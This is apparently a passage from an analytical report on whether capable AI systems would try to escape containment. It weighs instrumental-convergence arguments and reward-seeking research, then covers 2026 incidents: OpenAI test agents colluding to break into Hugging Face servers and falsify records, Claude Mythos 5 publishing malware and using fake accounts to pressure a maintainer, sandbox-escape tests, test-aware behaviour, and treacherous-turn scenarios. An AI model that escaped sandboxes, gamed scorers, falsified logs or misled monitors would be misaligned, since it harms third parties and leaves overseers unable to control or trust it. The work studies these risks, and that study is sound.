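An AI with free access to the internet could rent a computer and do almost anything there that it could do in the box. Leaving would therefore give it nearly all the options it had inside, along with many more, and expanding the box would not change that. But some things may be available only inside. For example, an AI that wants its operators' approval could not get it by renting a computer elsewhere.

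J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, grants the assumption of random goals for the sake of argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave less to chance. As Thorstad summarises the work, they may also tend to keep their options open, but disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

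A small case shows the bias against chance. An agent assigns each of four states a value drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. It can choose either of two states for certain, or toss a coin between the other two. With no bias, the coin toss would be the best of the three choices a third of the time. It is the best only 7/24 of the time, about 29 per cent, because averaging two values pulls the result towards the middle.

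An escape attempt is a gamble, so this bias generally counts against it. But staying may also be a gamble if the operators might delete or retrain the AI, and a successful escape would remove that uncertainty. The bias is also small in the example, which fits Gallow's view that instrumental rationality alone supports much weaker conclusions than Bostrom drew.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Bostrom and his critics. It accepts that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they give, and that in those cases instrumental convergence does not predict what the agent will choose. Instrumental convergence should be more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superhuman AI might have that chance if nobody could stop it once it was out. The prediction is much less certain if escaping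 would only gain the AI some rented servers.

### What goals does training produce?

All the critics demand evidence about the goals that AIs really have. Developers train modern models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader (usually an automated program) scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This does not always produce the goal the developers intended. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin.

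A language model might learn to aim for the grader's approval itself, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward hacking, by contrast, means getting a high score by unintended means. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, explains the difference in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). An AI that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward without knowing that a reward existed. A model that considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

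Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by making a model believe that its grader rewarded the opposite of what its developers wanted. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader rewarded completing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the copies' behaviour.

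The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested. To check their method, they first tried it on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3, which had received no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

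| Checkpoint | When it believed the grader rewarded task completion | When it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it saw any of the fake documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at about the 87 per cent rate shown in the table. So learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little, but learning that it rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. In some cases, the model acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before siding with the grader.

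On average across 14 evaluations, the late checkpoints also followed the grader more on trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it that had been taught to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating one by 86.

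These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the LessWrong member vigji, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the details of training. Safety training could also have changed the behaviour of the o3 checkpoints.

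Teun van der Weij and colleagues have begun to work out why such a trait might spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they introduce a framework that measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward on about 100 attempts, while working out what the grader wants and doing it can earn reward on all 10,000.

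An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end of training, provided the training was varied enough.

However, doing what the developers intend also works on every kind of task, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from the grader's mistakes, because a reward-seeker can exploit a grader that accepts bad work, while an honest model loses points. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training may favour, and concludes that such motives are far from certain to arise. Developers can reduce the pressure towards them by bringing the behaviour they reward closer to the behaviour they want.

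### Would a reward-seeker leave the box?

A reward-seeker seems to have little reason to escape, because the grader is inside the box with it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a pure reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so separate copies would have no shared goal to work towards. Many such AIs would also be content with something their operators could easily provide. Under the decision rule, raising the value of staying from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the threshold for leaving from 90 to 99 per cent.

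But operators would have to make sure that the grader never rewarded a break-out. If the grader checks only whether a task is complete, and a barrier stands between the AI and the answer, the AI can earn the reward by getting past the barrier. Babcock and colleagues' imagined Super Mario player broke out of its software for this reason. The results from o3 suggest that such an AI might stay inside while it expected the grader to penalise an escape, and leave when it thought nobody would check.

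Whether the AI would want to get out also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it cares only about its score for the next hour, it may need to reach the computer that records the score, but it has no use for the rest of the world. An AI that cares about its score for years to come has a reason to stop people from ever lowering that score, much like Omohundro's chess robot. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker might, at the extreme, try to seize control of the reward process.

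They also distinguish an AI that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. If the second kind escaped, its graders might no longer be able to affect that goal, and it would then have no reason to keep pleasing them. They cannot tell the two apart from their experiment, because both kinds do what they think the grader rewards while someone is watching. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the late o3 checkpoint had any goal, beyond a better score, that escape would serve.

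Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers safer than AIs that scheme for long-term power, but still expects "wildly superhuman" fitness-seekers to pose an enormous risk of loss of control. That is plausible, because a superhuman AI could find ways to raise its score that its operators had not thought to penalise. Some of those ways would probably involve escaping containment, even if the AI had no interest in being free.

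## What have AI systems done when a way out was open?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test scored them. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without internet access and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much the models could do.

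OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all installed software through the same internal service. Agents stuck on their tasks discovered they could use it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, carried out the investigation with one from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

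OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so no more than about 6 per cent of them used the message board. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

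### A mistake about the scoring

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They aimed to learn how the scorer worked, and how to fool it, from records of other runs stored on Hugging Face. METR found that this was a more important goal for the agents than stealing answers.

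The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be mentioned there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up, and that the ones that drove the incident had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. If the agents had been able to report a broken task and stop, they might never have looked for a way out.

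Some agents did more than try to raise their own scores, running experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others useful information. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access, passwords and information for the group. This looks a lot like the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although the agents sought these things to cheat on a test.

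The agents persuaded each other, though they did not have to persuade anyone at OpenAI to let them out. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them hard to take part in the risky experiments. In another case, an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. A second agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another, because they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

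At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied showed interest in falsifying records of their own actions. In small trials, about 7 per cent succeeded. The agents that gave a reason said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human. The false records would still have misled an overseer who relied on them.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove confidential information, though METR said it had disclosed any important omissions. The investigators did not try to establish how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

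OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced them. The cheating included searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the environment.

### When OpenAI noticed

The break-in followed two months of smaller incidents. The table draws on OpenAI's two accounts and, for 16 July, on The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

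| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the software service | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service | An alert led staff to the test, but they decided not to stop it |
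| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought the service down | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new message board and got online again | OpenAI had resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
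| 20–21 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice that something was wrong, nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents online. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

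Yann LeCun blamed the incident on leaky sandboxes, and the record partly supports him. OpenAI had connected thousands of supposedly isolated agents to one shared service that could reach the internet. OpenAI also says its product guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But the agents got through by finding flaws that the service's developer did not know about, and after OpenAI closed one set of routes, they found another within days. A better-designed sandbox would have been harder to leave, but its designers would still have had to account for thousands of persistent agents looking for mistakes.

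### When the internet was already open

Anthropic searched its records in summer 2026 and found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises, where models might be expected to hack. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open, so it could reach the internet without having to break containment.

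The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It published malicious software in the public repository that most Python programmers use, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used a password that one of those systems leaked to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that all this was simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it was not.

Anthropic at first accepted that explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

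Other models behaved differently. An internal research model of about the same ability spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and attacked. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

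Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents of a goal beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to conceal anything or work with other agents. It searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases and found none as serious. Claude had no way out in most of those transcripts, so dividing four by 481 million would not give its escape rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. That rate is for one model and one exercise.

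In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Among the known incidents, this comes closest to an AI-box game, because an AI tried to get approval from a person who had the power to refuse. However, the maintainer controlled a software project, not the AI's containment, and did not know that the other party was an AI. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

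AISI's researchers later recreated the exercise in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar but less pronounced behaviour in models from other companies. The results undermine the idea that the model was simply confused about where it was.

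Milder cases have turned up outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. It sorts the cases into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
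- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access code.
- It got around the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier incidents. These cases are still useful evidence that a model may treat a restriction as an obstacle even in a task less dramatic than a hacking exercise. They do not show how often this happens, because Anthropic published examples but no rate.

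### Siren: routine work in a weak sandbox

To measure what models do during ordinary work, Anthropic gave them routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Something outside each sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help the model finish its task. Nobody told the models to leave the sandbox or gave them permission to.

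Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same ones. Many scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards that come with its products. To protect real systems, it placed each weak sandbox inside a secure one (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

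Siren separately measures whether a model reaches or tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use is misaligned, meaning that no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5.

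If every case of misaligned use began with the model reaching outside, then between 2 and 8 per cent of the times the newest models reached outside ended in misaligned use. Usually they only looked around, or used what they found in a way the task could be read as allowing. Reaching outside may already count as an escape, but people who worry about escape mostly worry about what the model does next, and the newest models did far better on that.

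Anthropic ran a separate escape test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, that measured how often a model used material from outside its sandbox. The rate was 39 per cent for Mythos 5, 5.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The results show the same general pattern as Siren's, but the rates are not directly comparable because the scenarios and measures differ.

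Anthropic then changed the instructions and tools to see what made models stay inside. The table shows the effects that Faisal reports.

| Change | How often the models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its limits | 68 to 96% less often |
| Remove text that gives the model broad authority or tells it to search thoroughly | 23 to 26 percentage points lower in five of the six models |
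| Give the model a tool for reporting weaknesses | 7 to 33 percentage points lower |
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| State the rules, add the reporting tool and check each action before it runs | 0 to 3.7% of scenarios |

One of the six rules required the model to stop and say so if it lacked something the task needed. With the three safeguards in the last row combined, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5.

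These results suggest that many of the models went outside because they interpreted the task as allowing it. An AI determined to get out would be unlikely to stay because of six sentences in its instructions. The large effect of the reporting tool also fits what happened at OpenAI, where agents given impossible tasks had no good way to stop.

Siren does not measure how good the models are at breaking out, because Anthropic had already weakened the sandboxes. In an earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview, Futurism reported, a simulated user instructed the model to try to escape. Success in such a test would show that the model could escape, but it would be little evidence of what the model does when nobody tells it to escape.

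### How far this supports the claim

The incidents show that AI systems sometimes go past their limits without anyone telling them to, and that they can do so without persuading a gatekeeper. The AI-box experiments could not address this. The agents at OpenAI never asked to be let out, so a guard trained to resist every argument would have made no difference.

The third step of the claim, that the AI tries to get out, therefore has support, at least for some systems. The fourth step also has support, for sandboxes like OpenAI's. Support is much harder to find for the strong form of the first step, in which the AI pursues something nobody asked for. Claude kept trying to solve its exercises, and OpenAI's agents were still trying to pass a test, even when they had drifted a long way from their original tasks.

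The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but they did it for the sake of a score, which limits what anyone can infer about a superhuman AI that wants freedom or power.

Differences between models are also evidence against the idea that nearly every capable AI would behave this way. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In Siren, misaligned use fell by a factor of at least 16 between Mythos 5 and the newest models. Mythos 5.2 is a successor to Mythos 5, so weaker abilities probably do not explain the drop. If propensity can change that much between versions, it depends heavily on how developers train a model and does not simply rise with intelligence.

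The rate is still high at 30 per cent, and Anthropic does not fully know why it fell. 杨 reports that the company's researchers think training about boundaries may have helped, but that other factors remain unclear. Anthropic therefore cannot be sure that the rate will stay down in its next model.

### Did the models know it was a test?

Newer models may behave better in tests at least partly because they recognise or suspect that someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from evaluation awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

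Evaluation awareness is now very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure measures how often the model considered this possibility, not how often it believed it or changed its behaviour. A careful model might well consider it in real use too.

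Other figures are lower because they measure something else. A model can suspect a test without writing that down, so Anthropic also uses tools that read some of the model's internal activity. In April, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Mythos Preview had privately suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted the transcripts in which the readings connected such a suspicion to a definite choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the share was 43 per cent, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

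cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of what those choices were worth, in either direction. Did the suspicion make Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, and by how much? Without an answer, readers don't know how far to discount the good results.

A small calculation shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 1 per cent of all runs. (The 1 per cent is invented, and the 96 per cent comes from AISI's tests and not from Siren.) The overall rate is a weighted average:

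0.01 = 0.96 × (rate when it suspects a test) + 0.04 × (rate when it does not)

A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of test runs, and suspects a test in 96 per cent of them, may misbehave far more often when it doesn't suspect one. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate is 1 per cent whether or not the model suspects a test. If the model always behaves when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 4 per cent of runs, and the rate in those is 0.01 / 0.04, or 25 per cent.

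Suspecting a test can also make a model more likely to misbehave. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated, and in Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. In the calculation, if all the misbehaviour happens when the model suspects a test, the rate in the remaining runs is zero. A result of 1 per cent is therefore compatible with a rate anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent in those remaining runs, which matter most.

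In an unusual case, OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they knew they were in an evaluation and were constantly thinking about its scorer. Awareness of a test makes a model behave well only if the model expects the test to reward good behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model can also mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the model may stop behaving well once the test ends.

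Tests can also give reassuring results simply because nobody thought of the right situation to test. Before Mythos 5 was released, Anthropic's tests of its behaviour put it roughly level with Opus 4.8 and ahead of nearly all earlier Claude models. Those tests did not reveal what it would do on the open internet. Anthropic attributes this to never having tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits.

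Monitoring real use would avoid part of the difficulty, but a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. These monitors missed the incident because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

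Testers can also make their tests more realistic. UK AISI did this with three of Anthropic's 2025 models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5) and found no case of them sabotaging research. When it ran real tasks through its test software, the models could not reliably tell them from the originals, but they could still recognise some of the scenarios written to test safety. That will be hard to fix for escape tests in particular, because a sandbox with a hole in it and a useful password just outside would look suspicious in ordinary work.

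## What would make escape reliable and not merely possible?

Even an AI with a small chance of escaping at each opportunity will probably escape eventually if it has enough opportunities. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent each time, regardless of earlier outcomes. The chance that the AI stays contained through *n* opportunities is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 100 opportunities and over 99 per cent after 500.

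Five hundred is small compared with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in its July 2026 tests alone. At that scale, much lower rates also matter, because something with a one-in-10,000 chance, tried 10,000 times, has the same 63 per cent chance of happening at least once.

But if 500 different AIs each have one opportunity with a 1 per cent chance of success, only five will escape on average. It is then almost certain that some AI will escape, but false that a superhuman AI will reliably escape. For the same calculation to show reliable escape, a single AI would need all 500 opportunities, and its operators might not let it keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of getting the AI caught and shut down for good, and otherwise changes nothing. The AI then has only about a 9 per cent chance of escaping before it is caught.

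### When the chances are linked

Real opportunities to escape are rarely independent. The table compares independent chances with two hypothetical alternatives that also start with a 1 per cent risk. In the "hidden flaw" column, one box in ten has a flaw that gives the AI a 9.1 per cent chance of escaping at every opportunity, and the other nine give it a 0.1 per cent chance. In the "repairs" column, developers halve the risk after every 100 opportunities.

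| Opportunities | Independent | Hidden flaw | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% | 63% |
| 500 | 99% | 45% | 86% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 87% |

A first escape is less likely when it depends on a hidden flaw, because most boxes are sound, but once one AI has found the flaw, many others may escape the same way. At OpenAI, all the agents on the message board got out through a single shared software service. One escape can also make the next one easier. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that writes about AI risk, describes how agents in a later test found keys that the Hugging Face attackers had left in a shared store. They used the keys to gain administrator access to OpenAI's own computers. Anyone who treated the two break-ins as independent would have underestimated the risk of the second.

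Repairs help only if developers find the cause. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) counts three successive groups of cooperating agents at OpenAI between May and July, and the later groups built on what earlier ones had left behind. In the table, the chance of an escape levels off at 87 per cent only because the developers keep halving the risk for ever. If they could never get the risk below 0.1 per cent, an escape would again become almost certain in the long run.

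How reliably a model escapes also depends on its training. The model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to Patel, the company was training it to collaborate with other agents and to keep going when a task felt impossible. We could infer little about a more cautious model from an escape rate measured on that one. Running a thousand copies of one model also doesn't give a thousand independent tries, since copies with the same training tend to make similar choices.

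### An AI that waits

These calculations assume that the AI takes every opportunity, whatever the odds. A more capable AI might wait for a good one. Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI cooperates while it is weak, because resistance would get it corrected or shut down, and turns on its operators once it expects to win. Its goals need not change. In *AGI Ruin*, written for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky predicts that an AI with hostile goals would give "no sign of value misalignment" until it was nearly certain of victory.

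Suppose an AI will try to escape only when its chance of success is above 90 per cent, and this chance rises from 1 to 95 per cent over several versions. Its developers would see no attempts from the early versions, and then one with a 95 per cent chance of working. This is the clearest way escape could become reliable, because the AI chooses when to try.

To wait for a good moment to escape, the AI would need goals that conflict with its operators' wishes, a good estimate of its chances, and the ability to hide both. Waiting is also risky. If developers have a 5 per cent chance each month of retraining or replacing the AI in a way that removes its goals, those goals have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting two years (0.95²⁴). The AI might do better to try early despite poor odds, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait for a good moment.

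Yudkowsky's second argument does not depend on the AI being patient. He thinks developers must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone. One of his examples is an AI that could get online without permission and then build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. OpenAI's agents got online without permission but are not known to have tried the second step.

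He also doubts that weaker systems would reveal all the problems in time. Superintelligent systems, he argues, have the problem of deliberately looking better behaved than they are. If this problem first appears at a typical point for such problems, about half of the others will first appear later. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, but they would have to guess correctly what those problems were, and their solutions would have to keep working in a far more intelligent system.

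Some of OpenAI's agents, which were nowhere near able to kill everyone, falsified records to fool an automated scorer. This is a crude version of the deception Yudkowsky describes, and it supports people who expect early warnings. It doesn't refute him, because he estimates that half of the problems would still be to come, though his estimate is only a guess about what is typical.

Having only one try makes failure far worse but no more likely. A team with a 10 per cent chance of getting something wrong on its first try has the same chance whether or not it gets a second. To conclude that escape is reliable, one must also believe that the first try will very probably fail. Yudkowsky believes this because he thinks today's methods cannot give a very intelligent AI the right goals, but that is a separate and much more disputed claim.

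### Gradual or sudden?

The first critical try would be much less frightening if the AI were only slightly more capable than one developers had already studied. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, did not see why they expected a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to stop. If progress comes in small steps, weaker systems should fail first, in similar ways and with less damage. Developers could then fix each generation with help from the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that can be tested safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, just as tests on Earth may not show how a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

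The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far for the gradual view. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have long argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose dangers will emerge step by step. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they note that the rogue agents became widely known while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was relatively small. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected people to respond badly to shocks, a claim Kraus thought needed much more support than they gave it.

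But a failure should count as "visible" only if the right people notice it in time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that outsiders learned only in August how serious it had been. Several people at OpenAI had seen warning signs before the attack. Weaker systems did fail first, as the gradual view predicts, but the company still missed the chance to prevent the larger failure.

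Faster progress leaves developers less time to respond. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, models would improve as much during a three-month repair as they used to in six months.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent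 further acceleration over the next year.

This last finding matters more than the exact multiple. If the pace stays at double, progress that would have taken ten years at the old rate will take five. If the pace doubles again after each year's worth of that progress, all ten years' worth will take 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024 of a year, or just under one year. Progress could then pass through every intermediate level, but developers would have only weeks at the later ones. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, less than a year away. METR's measurement is consistent with that extrapolation, but also with a pace that stays at double or slows again.

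Progress has not been perfectly smooth so far either. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research institute Epoch AI found a one-off jump in performance when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. This was a real break from the earlier trend, but far too small to take a harmless system to world domination in one step.

A gradual approach also depends on measuring each step. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has already found one possible late warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had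 plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### There is no single human level to cross

Today's models are very uneven in ability, although the phrase "from human to superhuman" suggests that an AI passes people in everything at about the same time. Kraus noted that Sable, the fictional AI that takes over the world in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, could solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time the story began. In November 2026, nearly a year after Kraus wrote, Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude, but there is no sign that Claude could take over the world. Other models that year misread a scoring rule and attacked a company as a result.

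An AI needs several abilities to escape, such as hacking, persuasion, concealment and long-term planning, and it may be superhuman at one while still poor at the others. An AI that is excellent at hacking but poor at concealment will probably get out and then get caught, which is roughly what happened in July. Such uneven abilities make an early, visible failure more likely.

The unevenness of AI abilities can also mislead people. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to it and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. Anyone who judged the danger by a model's average ability would have made the same mistake. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

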